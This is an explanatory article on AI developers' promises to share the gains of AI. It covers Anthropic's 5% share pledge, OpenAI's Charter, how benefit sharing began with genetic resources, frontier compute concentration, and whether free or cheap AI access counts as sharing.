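# Promises by AI Developers to Share the Gains of AI

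## What is a benefit-sharing commitment?

On October 18, 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, pledged 5% of its shares to a new fund for public purposes, provided its stockholders agree. Its board may add more shares if the company's value rises, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026).

The pledge is an example of a benefit-sharing commitment, a public promise by an AI developer to pass some of the gains of AI to people who would not otherwise receive them. Most such promises come from frontier developers, the companies that train AI systems at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. The promises vary widely. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, once capped what its investors could earn. Other companies offer cheap or free access to their systems, and some have done little more than mention humanity in a mission statement. These promises reflect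 a worry about who will end up with the money. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, says that advanced AI could produce very large gains and that these may not spread widely by default.

Gains can spread without anyone promising anything. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) distinguishes the passive spread of resources through markets from deliberate sharing. Only deliberate sharing counts here, so a price cut made because a rival has cut its prices does not qualify. This makes additionality (whether a promise delivers anything that would not have happened without it) a difficulty for the whole subject. Dennis and colleagues put it first among their five challenges to benefit sharing. They noted that people in more than 150 countries had already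 downloaded free models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times, and that the price of using the leading paid models was falling.

### Six questions to put to a promise

One can judge what a commitment is worth by examining six parts: who gives, what and how much they give, who receives it, what triggers the giving, who decides where the gains go, and who can enforce the promise if the giver stops. The giver may be the company, or its founders using their own wealth. Anthropic's founders have separately committed to donate 80% of their wealth, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Those donations cost the other stockholders nothing, whereas new shares that a company creates for a fund come at the expense of all existing stockholders. The trigger may be a date, a level of profit, or a board vote that may never happen. It also matters whether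 the people who decide where the gains go can change the terms later.

A mission statement answers very few of these questions. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has the mission to "ensure AI benefits everyone" and to help solve humanity's biggest problems. This identifies the speaker and names everyone as the intended recipients, but it specifies no amount and no event that would trigger any action, so it is hard to imagine what a breach would look like. Putting such words in a formal document does not help much. Google printed its motto "Don't Be Evil" prominently in the prospectus for its 2004 stock market listing, but the words had no legal force, according to Boston 25 News.

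Anthropic's pledge does better, though it was far from complete when announced. It made clear who was giving and how large the initial stake was, but it offered only possibilities for recipients, such as large donations to nonprofits or direct payments to "specific populations". The board can add another 2% of the shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline, but Sultan and Shah, in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*, noted that the company had not disclosed the baseline. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* reports that the fund's governance, eligibility rules and timetable were also unspecified.

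### Shares, valuations and company form

Equity is ownership of a company, divided into shares. An ordinary share gives its holder a claim on part of the profits and a vote at stockholders' meetings, but a company can separate the two, as Anthropic has. Anthropic held its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the general public, in November 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that, after the sale, Amazon and Google hold a class of stock with the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but no vote on general matters. The seven co-founders, through a separate company, hold one special share with 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits. Whether a gift of equity includes any influence over the company therefore depends on the class of share.

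A valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. The market sets that price every trading day for a listed company, while a private company's price comes from what its latest investors agreed to pay. A fund that owns shares has no money from them to spend until it sells some, borrows against them or receives a dividend. The value of its stake also changes with the share price. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting, puts the fund's 5% at nearly 850 million shares, or about $80 billion at $95 each. At the IPO price of $83, the same shares come to about $70 billion.

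Dilution is the shrinking of an owner's percentage when the company issues new shares to somebody else. Anthropic's fundraising of May 2026 makes a convenient example. The company raised $65 billion in a deal that valued it at $965 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding* (2026). That figure is "post-money", as Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* specifies, meaning that it includes the new cash. Before the deal, then, the company was worth $900 billion, and the new investors came away with 65/965 of it, or about 6.7%. Take someone who had owned exactly 5% beforehand and bought nothing in the round:

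- stake before: 5% of $900 billion = $45 billion
- stake after: 5% × (900/965) ≈ 4.66%
- value after: 4.66% of $965 billion ≈ $45 billion

The holder's stake is worth no less on paper, because the company now has $65 billion more in the bank. But the holder's share of future profits has dropped from 5% to about 4.7%, and it could keep falling because AI companies raise money often. Anyone who promises 5% of a company has to decide whether that means 5% today or 5% permanently.

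A public benefit corporation is a US company form whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside stockholders' returns. Anthropic and OpenAI both take this form. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrated its use to Boston 25 News with the sale of Twitter to Elon Musk. Musk offered so much more than the company seemed to be worth that the directors could hardly refuse, whatever they thought of him as an owner. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, the law could have required them to consider more than the price.

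Under the public benefit form, the company chooses its own purpose and has wide leeway in judging whether it has served it. Dennis and colleagues point out that Anthropic's status does not oblige it to hand over profits above any threshold. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a post about the body without a financial stake that elects most of its board, notes that in an ordinary corporation only stockholders have the right to elect, remove and sue directors. The public benefit form widens what directors may and must consider, but it does not give the intended beneficiaries a board seat or the right to sue. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the public benefit starts to cost money.

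### Where the idea came from

The term "benefit sharing" is older than the AI industry and developed around genetic resources, the plants, microbes and other living material from which a company may develop a drug or a crop. For a long time, collectors could take samples from species-rich countries and owe those countries nothing. In the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, governments recognised each state's sovereign rights over its genetic resources and made the fair and equitable sharing of the benefits one of the treaty's three objectives. A company that wanted samples would need the country's informed consent and an agreement on terms.

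The Nagoya Protocol of 2010 established many of the mechanisms for this kind of benefit sharing. Its annex lists the kinds of benefit the parties can agree on, from access fees and royalties to training and joint research. The protocol also requires member states to take measures so that users in their territory follow the consent rules of the country the material came from. Benefit sharing in this sense is a trade between a party that provides the plant and a party that provides the laboratory, both named in a contract.

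In April 2000, the ethics committee of the Human Genome Organisation, an international association of geneticists, recommended that all of humanity share in the benefits of genetic research, including people who had taken no part in it. This dropped the earlier requirement that recipients must first have contributed something. The committee also recommended that profit-making companies devote a percentage of their annual net profit, for example 1% to 3%, to health care infrastructure or humanitarian work. The recommendations were not binding.

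The AI field adopted this looser version. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, held a meeting of researchers at Asilomar, California, that produced 23 principles. The two that concern the gains from AI are the shared-benefit principle, that AI technologies "should benefit and empower as many people as possible", and the shared-prosperity principle, that the wealth AI creates should be shared broadly for the good of all humanity.

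Neither specifies who should provide the benefits. *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible* (Conn, 2018) collects reactions to the shared-benefit principle, which show how much its signatories could disagree about while endorsing the same sentence. Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist, read it as a commitment made in advance that advanced AI "is not a private good", whichever company or nation gets it first. John Havens, of the engineers' association IEEE, wanted it to state explicitly that people should benefit whatever their wealth or their country's. The philosopher Patrick Lin objected that benefiting as many people as possible is a consequentialist aim, one that judges actions by their total results, and can justify serious harm to a few for the sake of the many. This matters in practice because AI could make most people better off while a minority lose their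 livelihoods, and the principle as worded would count that as a success.

The first principle in OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, is headed "broadly distributed benefits." In it, the company committed to use "any influence we obtain over AGI's deployment" for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. The Charter defines AGI, artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI also declared that its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to put someone else's interests first, and the person owed the duty usually enforces it by suing, which humanity cannot do. The Charter's promise concerns influence and does not mention money, although readers have often taken the heading to mean that OpenAI would share its profits.

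Set against the six parts, the documents look like this:

| | Contract under the Nagoya Protocol | Human Genome Organisation, 2000 | OpenAI Charter, 2018 | Anthropic's pledge, as announced in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives | The user of the genetic material | Profit-making companies | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| What | Fees, royalties, training or joint research | A percentage of annual net profit, for example 1–3% | Its influence over how AGI comes into use | 5% of its shares, possibly more later |
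| To whom | The country of origin, sometimes a local community | Health care infrastructure or humanitarian work | All people | Examples only: nonprofits, "specific populations" |
| Trigger | Access to the material, or sale of a product | A profit in the year | Gaining influence over AGI | Stockholder approval; for additions, a 50% rise in value and the board's consent |
| Who decides | Both sides, by contract | Nobody named | OpenAI | The board, for additions; for grants, undisclosed |
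| Who can enforce | Either side, through the courts | Nobody | Nobody named | No outside party named |

The Charter's vagueness can be defended because in 2018 nobody knew whether AGI would produce profits, cheap services or something else, and a precise promise might have covered the wrong thing. An argument for precision is that a company can most easily give up a share of its profits before it has any. Under the Windfall Clause, a 2020 proposal based on that reasoning, AI firms would promise in advance to give away a rising share of any extremely large profits.

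### What a company can share

Dennis and colleagues divide what can be shared into three groups that roughly match the stages of the business: the inputs to an AI system, the system itself, and the money it earns. They had sharing between countries in mind, but the division works equally well within one.

Development resources are the computing power, data, skilled people, and technical knowledge needed to train a model. Governments could pool computing power much as European states pooled money for the particle physics laboratory CERN, or a company could subsidise cloud computing for developers in poor countries. The report also discusses data trusts, which would license data to developers for a percentage of the revenue, much like the old bargain over genetic material. These resources depend on each other, so a country that receives advanced chips but has no engineers to run them gains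 little. Wider access to the means of building powerful AI would also let more people build something dangerous.

Access means letting people use finished systems through an app, a programming interface on which other firms can build their own products, or a model that anyone can download. Companies could charge less in poorer countries, as Netflix and Amazon's cloud business already do. Those firms do so because it is profitable, which makes access the easiest benefit to get a company to share but also hard to distinguish from ordinary selling.

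Financial proceeds include cash, shares and tax revenue. Their advantage is that recipients choose how to use them. A village that receives money can buy AI services or repair its well. Companies could pay the money out themselves, or governments could tax AI profits and spend the revenue. The report also suggests an international version of an "AI Growth Bond", under which a public body would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends. These shares would tend to gain value in the futures where AI disrupts the economy most, so they would work partly as insurance. One obstacle is that directors have duties to their stockholders, who may ask why the company is giving their money away. It is also hard to decide which people or governments should receive the money.

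A company can share benefits in several of these ways at once. Anthropic shares access by giving nonprofits and scientific institutions discounts on Claude, and its new fund would hold a claim on financial proceeds. But these forms of sharing are poor substitutes for one another. In a shorter post with the same title as the full report, Clare, Manning and Dennis judged money the most flexible of the three for recipients, but acknowledged that it may do nothing for people who object to having no part in developing AI.

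## How does taking part in building AI differ from sharing in its gains?

A person who complains of having no part in AI may want to help build it, to get some of what it earns, or to influence what companies do with it. Talk of "broad participation" tends not to distinguish these demands, so a company can meet one while appearing to meet all three.

Participation in development means helping to make AI systems, as a researcher, builder, data supplier or owner of computing power. Distribution of benefits concerns who receives the money, services and other goods that AI produces, whether or not they helped to make it. A say in decisions is power to influence what developers build, how people use it and where the gains go. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has written that he wants the "benefits of, access to, and governance of AGI" shared widely and fairly, which covers distribution and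 a say in decisions but not participation in development.

### Four senses of "democratising AI"

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) quotes Altman's line and identifies four things AI companies meant by "democratising", a word they often used. Democratising use makes AI systems easier for many people to use, which was Stability AI's stated aim when it released its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Democratising development helps a wider range of people design and build AI systems. Democratising profits spreads the money that goes to the companies in control, whether through philanthropy, taxes or an advance promise such as the Windfall Clause. Democratising governance spreads influence over decisions about use, development and profits.

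The development and governance senses that Seger and colleagues describe correspond closely to participation in development and a say in decisions. Use and profits both fall under distribution of benefits, but people can benefit in other ways too. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain from using it, and somebody could use it to find toxins for chemical weapons. A small group could run it under tight control while everyone who needs the resulting medicines gets them. Those patients would benefit without using the AI or receiving any of the profits. A later survey of how researchers use the term, *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024), lists the third sense as "benefits", which is wide enough to include them.

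The two divisions also classify suppliers of training data differently. Seger and colleagues discuss, as part of sharing profits, payment for artists and programmers whose work was used to train a model. In the threefold division, these people have already taken part in development, often without knowing it, and whether to pay them is a separate question.

Seger and colleagues rank governance above wider use, development and profit-sharing because they think those three are good only when the people affected want them. Those people may prefer restrictions, as they do for some medicines and for nuclear weapons. This argument is persuasive for dangerous systems but less so for the gains. A majority could decide in a fair vote to keep the gains from a minority, and the minority would still have a complaint. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026)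 that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who contributed nothing to it. They treat this claim as separate from any right to a say in governing the technology, although they think many people probably have that right too.

### Having one without the others

In October 2026 Alaska began paying each eligible resident $1,200, the amount announced in the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). The state saves part of its oil wealth in a fund that voters created in 1976 and has paid dividends from it since 1982. More than 600,000 of roughly 740,000 residents were due to receive one in 2025, according to Fortune (2025). A dentist gets the same amount as an oil driller, so she shares in the gains without taking part in the industry.

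She does have some say, since she votes for the legislators who set the amount, but her vote has not protected the dividend very well. In 2025 the dividend was $1,000, and Fortune reported that the old formula would have produced about $3,800. KSTK (2026), a local radio station, reported that legislators settled on another $1,000 for 2026, plus $200 to share the extra revenue from high oil prices. Children also qualify for the dividend but cannot vote.

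A contract data worker helps build AI by writing sample answers or ranking a model's answers, and the developer trains the next version on her judgements. One could call her wage a share of the gains, and for some workers it may be a good wage, but she agrees to the rate in advance and it stays the same however much the model earns. She owns no equity and has no influence over what the model is for. The volunteers behind BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, received no wage. Seger and colleagues describe how the AI company Hugging Face, with French government funding, coordinated more than 1,000 of them for a year to produce a model that works in 46 languages.

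A shopkeeper might answer customers' questions with a model whose developer has made the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, free to download. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, but large models need expensive chips, so she pays a hosting company to run it for her. The host keeps the profit, and the developer may earn nothing. The shopkeeper gains whatever the service is worth to her beyond its price, but she has no claim on anyone's profits and no influence over the next version. The fourfold scheme is more useful here because it separates her use of the model from the money made on it.

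People whom a company consults about its model's rules may have a say in them without helping to build the model or sharing in its gains. Seger and colleagues report that Meta ran national and transnational pilots in which a representative group of people deliberated on difficult policy questions, and then scaled them up to a nearly global process. If a company ran something similar without paying the participants, they would at most have a say. Unless the company had agreed to be bound by the result, they would only be giving advice. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) found 26 organisations whose guidance encourages developers to shift decision power towards other people, but asking for opinions does not by itself do this.

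An arrangement can also combine building, benefiting and governing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that countries outside the US–China rivalry build advanced AI together, much as European states built Airbus. Each member would help build the system, benefit from it and have more say in governing it. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* calls for individual companies to experiment with forms of ownership that give more people decision-making authority as well as a share of the benefits.

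### Why so few people can build at the frontier

The final training run, which produces the model that a company releases, can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated $490 million for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. But most of the cost comes before that run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that roughly a tenth of this went to final runs. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the company never released. Over comparable twelve-month periods, the Chinese developer MiniMax spent $141 million and another, Z.ai, spent $216 million.

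The cost of building AI has risen steeply. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026.

A late starter may not need to match these sums, because it can learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip many of the failed experiments. It can also train on a leader's outputs, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to do this. If catching up works this way, late starters should spend a larger part of their budget on final runs than leaders do. Denain and Wu found that MiniMax spent 23% on final runs, Z.ai 12% and OpenAI 10%. They call the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies.

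Computing power is scarce as well as expensive. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much the five largest developers were using at the end of 2025, with Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, as the unit:

| Developer | Computing power, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
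| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

These add up to about 6.1 million, which is probably less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Much of the rest is used to recommend videos, select advertisements or serve other companies' customers. The leaders' share may also grow quickly. In Epoch's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20%, and their computing power grows a third faster than the world total each year, which would give them about 80% within five years.

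Those two companies rent most of their chips. Ownership of AI computing power is even more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Even a large national company can be far behind. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, according to a November 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

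Pay also affects where AI researchers work. In a 2024 study of training costs, Epoch AI found that research staff accounted for 29–49% of the cost of developing the models it examined closely. When Meta set out to catch up with its rivals in 2025, Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay packages, which universities and ministries probably cannot match. People without technical training, by contrast, need somebody to organise their involvement. *Participatory AI* (2025) reports an argument that involving large numbers of people would require investment in infrastructure comparable to what commercial AI needed.

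Frontier AI development is concentrated. Companies made more than 90% of notable models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and those behind the most capable systems increasingly keep their training code and data sizes secret. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counted 47 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024, but most of the 47 are not at the frontier. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

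### What open weights change

Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders take part after the most expensive work is over. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without asking permission, adapt it to a local language or trade, and look for flaws that its developer missed. Hosting companies can compete to offer the same model. The developer cannot withdraw the weights once they are public. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and somebody leaked them within about a week. By 2026 the best open models were, in Epoch's judgement, reasonably close in quality to the leading models.

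A person who adapts such a model takes part in development only in a limited way. The developer has already chosen the training data and most of the model's behaviour, and having the weights does not provide the computing power to train a successor. The developer may also keep that successor closed. The worldwide downloads of free models that Dennis and colleagues cite are therefore evidence of wide use, but they do not show how much building takes place.

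Seger and colleagues treat releasing models as only one of several ways to involve more people in AI development. The others include grants of computing power, training for people from under-represented groups, tools that need no programming, and coordinated projects like the one that produced BLOOM. BLOOM's volunteers helped build the model from the start, unlike someone who downloads a finished one.

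### Does wide building lead to wide gains?

Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, holds that progress and legitimacy come from broad participation and that good intentions at the leading companies are no substitute. His main concern is power. Many people who share his view also expect wide participation in building to spread the gains, and their argument goes roughly like this:

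1. People know their own needs better than a distant company does.
2. If more people can build AI, more of it will fit those needs.
3. People who help to build AI will get a fair part of what it earns.
4. So wide participation in building will spread the gains widely.

The claim about needs is mostly right. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, defended releasing Stable Diffusion by arguing that only the Vietnamese know what is best for people in Vietnam. AI products also have a well-documented tendency to work less well for some ethnic and geographic groups, which critics attribute partly to the lack of diversity among their developers.

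Whether more builders would fix this depends on the market. A company with a billion users has reason to make a good product in Vietnamese, and may make a better one than a local team with a small budget. Local building probably matters most for people who are too few or too poor to interest such a company, but they are also the least able to pay for it.

The step from building AI to earning from it is the weakest. The data worker and the BLOOM volunteers helped build AI but acquired no stake in it. *AI and the Economy* (2026) predicts that the early gains will go mostly to the owners of AI capital and intellectual property, highly skilled workers and large technology firms. Of these, only the highly skilled workers, a small group, benefit because of the work they do. For the earnings to be spread, participants would need to own something, which is a matter of predistribution (shaping who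 owns and earns in the first place).

More builders can still help people who build nothing, by competing on price. The OECD's figures are consistent with this, since prices fell while the number of developers rose fivefold, but they do not prove it, because better chips and methods also make AI cheaper. And 47 companies hardly amount to wide participation. Competition among a few dozen companies can make AI cheaper for users without any public involvement.

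### Can a few builders serve everyone?

Defenders of a concentrated industry start from the fact that people can benefit from a thing without making it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give the example of Nils Bohlin, a Volvo engineer who invented the three-point seat belt in 1959. Volvo let other manufacturers use the design without paying royalties, and it has saved an estimated 250,000 to 350,000 people in the United States alone, hardly any of whom had anything to do with designing cars.

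The defenders add that a few developers can build AI more cheaply and safely than many. If nine-tenths of a leading company's research computing goes to something other than the final training run, then ten rivals are probably repeating many of the same experiments. A small number of developers is also easier to supervise, and fewer people have access to dangerous systems. But each company's mistakes then have larger effects. Seger and colleagues point to the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, which followed a series of cost-cutting decisions by BP, and they expect fierce competition to tempt AI companies into similar decisions. That is as much a reason to worry about a crowded race as about concentration.

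The argument also depends on the gains eventually reaching everyone. *AI and the Economy* expects this to happen as the technology spreads, costs fall and competition forces companies to pass on the savings. That is hard to reconcile with a defence of having few builders, since competition weakens as their number falls. A January 2026 address published by Brookings warns that the firms that control computing power, data and distribution are already using them to dominate the products that others build on top.

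Gabriel and Kasirzadeh compare the seat belt with obstetric forceps. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births. They kept the instrument secret for more than three generations to protect their business. Other doctors got forceps only after Jan Palfijn, a Flemish surgeon who had independently invented a similar device, demonstrated his in 1723. Volvo and the Chamberlens were each the sole owner of a life-saving design, and the people who needed it had no influence over them. Access depended on the owner's choice and, in the case of the forceps, widened only when someone else could build them.

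## Does giving people cheap or free AI count as sharing the gains?

Most people who benefit from AI do so as users, and many pay nothing. Developers often point to these users when they explain how everyone will benefit. A company that gives away a chatbot may be giving up money, as Volvo did when it let other carmakers use its seat belt patent for free, or it may be looking for customers, as a supermarket does when it offers free samples. The user gets the same chatbot either way, but only a company that gives up money has shared a gain it could have kept.

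### How gains spread without a promise

Suppose an accounting firm uses AI to halve the time it spends on each tax return. If its clients can easily go elsewhere, the firm has to lower its fee, and the clients get most of the saving. Economists use the term "consumer surplus" for the value buyers get beyond what they pay. Someone who buys something for $20 but would have paid $30 has a surplus of $10.

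The saving may also go into wages. Accountants' pay rises if each can now serve more clients and employers compete to hire them, but it may fall if the firm needs fewer accountants. If the firm has few rivals, it can keep its fee the same, and its owners take the saving as profit. Some of that profit reaches ordinary people through pension funds, though most people own few shares.

Governments tax all of these gains and spend the revenue on the public. But the US federal government gets more than four-fifths of its revenue from personal income and payroll taxes and about a tenth from corporate income tax. If AI moves income from wages to profits, the government could have less to spend even if the country grows richer, unless it changes the tax rules.

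### How much innovators keep

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, estimated in 2004 how much of the value of new technology stays with the people who introduce it. He treated an innovation as a reduction in the cost of making a product. An innovator can keep the whole saving as profit if it has no competitors, but has to pass all of it on to customers if rivals copy the idea at once. For US businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001, Nordhaus estimated how much productivity growth had turned into profit beyond a normal return on capital, and how much into lower prices.

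He put the innovators' initial share at about 7% and judged that it shrank by about 20% a year as competitors caught up. An innovator whose innovation saves $100 a year would keep $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and about $2.30 in the sixth, while the $100 saving continues. The innovator's share over the whole life of an innovation comes to about 2.2%.

If AI follows this pattern, nearly all of its value will go to others, whether or not developers promise to share it. But the estimate is an average for a whole economy, and it depends on what counts as a normal return, which nobody can observe directly. And if AI added $5 trillion a year to the economy, even 2.2% of that would be $110 billion a year for a handful of companies.

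AI could also break this pattern. An innovator's share of the gains shrinks as rivals copy the innovation, but few companies can afford to copy a frontier model. Distillation and open models do make catching up cheaper. AI may also do whole jobs. A business that saves a $60,000 salary by using an AI system would pay up to $60,000 for it, so a developer with little competition could charge close to that amount. The developer and its customer would then split what used to be the worker's income. Competition between developers would lower the price, but the benefit would still go first to the business that cut the job.

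### What chatbots are worth to their users

Because most people pay little or nothing for chatbots, sales figures are a poor guide to what users gain. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the gain by surveying US adults who used AI tools, 1,491 in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all such tools for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a sum drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. They used the share who refused each amount to fit a curve showing how many users would keep access at any given price.

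In March 2026 the average user wanted $124.50 to go without AI for a month, up from $98 the summer before. The researchers multiplied this by 115 million US adult users and by twelve months to get about $172 billion a year. The companies earned far less from consumers, an estimated $14.2 billion worldwide in 2025.

Users valued AI very unevenly. Half would have given it up for a month for about $11.40, but the average value was $124.50. If everyone valued it at $11.40 a month, the total would be about $16 billion a year, close to the revenue figure. Much of the gap between the median and the average comes from the 12% who refused even $500. The researchers counted each of them as valuing AI at $500, which adds $60 to the average, or about half of it. If the seven offers went to equal numbers of people, about 270 respondents saw the $500 offer and about 33 turned it down. The fitted curve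 uses everyone's answers, so the total does not depend on those 33 alone, but the total is much less reliable than the median.

Nobody in the survey had to give anything up, and people often answer hypothetical questions about money differently from real ones. They also tend to demand more to part with something they have than they would pay to get it, so $124.50 is not what the average user would pay for a subscription. The estimate could also be too low, because the $500 ceiling leaves out anyone who values AI at more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that these biases probably affect every wave of the survey, which makes the growth more reliable than the level. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* updated the total to $183 billion for July 2026. The growth since March came from new users, while the value per user fell slightly.

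An earlier estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), put consumer surplus at $97 billion in 2024, compared with about $7 billion of US revenue. Collis has calculated from such figures that consumers got about 93% of the gains. That looks similar to Nordhaus's result, but it describes a period when AI companies were spending heavily to win users. The investors who valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026 presumably expected it to keep more of the gains later.

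The survey question also covered all AI tools at once, so the $172 billion is the value of having AI chatbots at all. If one company's chatbot disappeared, most of its users would move to another, and the researchers found no significant difference in value between the users of different products. For the typical user, any one company adds only the difference in value between its product and the next best one, which may be close to nothing.

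### The developers' case for access

OpenAI has argued most openly that access is the main thing to share. Its head of policy proposed a "Right to AI" in Semafor's *To get AI right, it should be a right*, comparing it with the right to public education that followed the Industrial Revolution. The comparison is awkward for a company, because the state is legally obliged to provide schools and taxpayers fund them, whereas OpenAI can change its free service whenever it likes. In an April 2026 policy paper quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the company argued that taking part in the AI economy should depend on "access to AI that is useful, affordable", and that this access need not include the most powerful models.

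Falling prices are part of the same case. In March 2025 OpenAI told the US government that the cost of using a given level of AI capability falls about tenfold every twelve months. The company also offers a free version of ChatGPT and a low-priced plan, ChatGPT Go. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) lists the plan at $8 a month in the US and reports that it was already available in 171 countries.

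Other developers give discounts to particular groups or publish what they make. Anthropic gives nonprofits discounts, and its *Claude for Nonprofits* describes a free course that teaches their staff to use AI for work such as grant writing. Meta has let people download its Llama models. Google DeepMind published the results of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. By 2022, anyone could look up more than 200 million predictions in a free database.

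A comparison with cash favours cheap or free access. If Anthropic's fund sold its 5% stake at the IPO price and divided the money equally among about 340 million Americans, each would get a one-time payment of roughly $205. The median user in the survey values a year of AI at about $137, and gets that value every year without anyone setting up a payment scheme. Access also reaches people faster than a fund that has yet to publish its rules. But the comparison credits the developers with the value of the whole market and assumes free AI would not have existed otherwise.

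### Would they have done it anyway?

Dennis and colleagues noted that companies have their own reasons to widen access, because they want new users and markets. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that it would test advertising in the free version of ChatGPT and in ChatGPT Go, while keeping its more expensive plans free of ads. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, the ads help pay for those two tiers, and free users can turn them off if they accept fewer messages. Free users are therefore worth money to OpenAI as an audience for ads, and may be worth more later as subscribers. About a quarter of the respondents in the March 2026 survey had a paid subscription.

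Google, Microsoft and xAI also offer free chatbots, without a charter like OpenAI's. A free tier is normal in this market, so it is weak evidence of sharing. OpenAI may well have been more generous than a purely commercial company would have been, for instance by setting higher usage limits. Only that extra generosity would count as sharing, and outsiders can't measure it because they can't observe what OpenAI would have done without its mission. OpenAI could also withdraw it without notice if it needed the computing power for paying customers.

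AlphaFold is a better example. A biologist who looks up a protein in its database does not become a Google customer, and drug companies can use the database too. Google DeepMind gained prestige and probably found it easier to recruit scientists, but it gave up money that drug companies would have paid for access. Some of this would have happened without the company. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington published a similar but less accurate system, RoseTTAFold, in July 2021, on the same day that DeepMind published AlphaFold's method. DeepMind's contribution was to provide better predictions, much sooner and for far more proteins.

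The company gave away less of the next version, AlphaFold 3, which was more valuable commercially. AlphaFold 3 can also predict how proteins interact with drug molecules, and DeepMind's sister company, Isomorphic Labs, designs drugs for profit. DeepMind introduced the model in May 2024 but at first offered it only through a website with daily limits. It released the code that November but restricted the model to non-commercial use.

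Meta had commercial reasons for releasing Llama, which make the releases look less like a sacrifice. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that giving the models away did not cut into Meta's revenue because selling access to them was not its business, and that he did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed system. The releases were still useful to people who could run or adapt the models, and Meta cannot withdraw them the way OpenAI could withdraw its free tier.

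### Claude Corps

In June 2026 Anthropic committed an initial $150 million to Claude Corps, a programme to train 1,000 people early in their careers and place them for a year with at least 400 American nonprofits, including a food bank in Texas and a marine conservation group in Florida. Applicants must be over 18 and have less than two years of full-time work experience, but do not need a degree. Fellows earn $85,000 plus benefits. The first cohort, of 100 people, was due to begin in October 2026, with two more in March and August 2027. Each host also gets a $10,000 grant and free credits for using Claude, as Gamboa reported in *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (2026).

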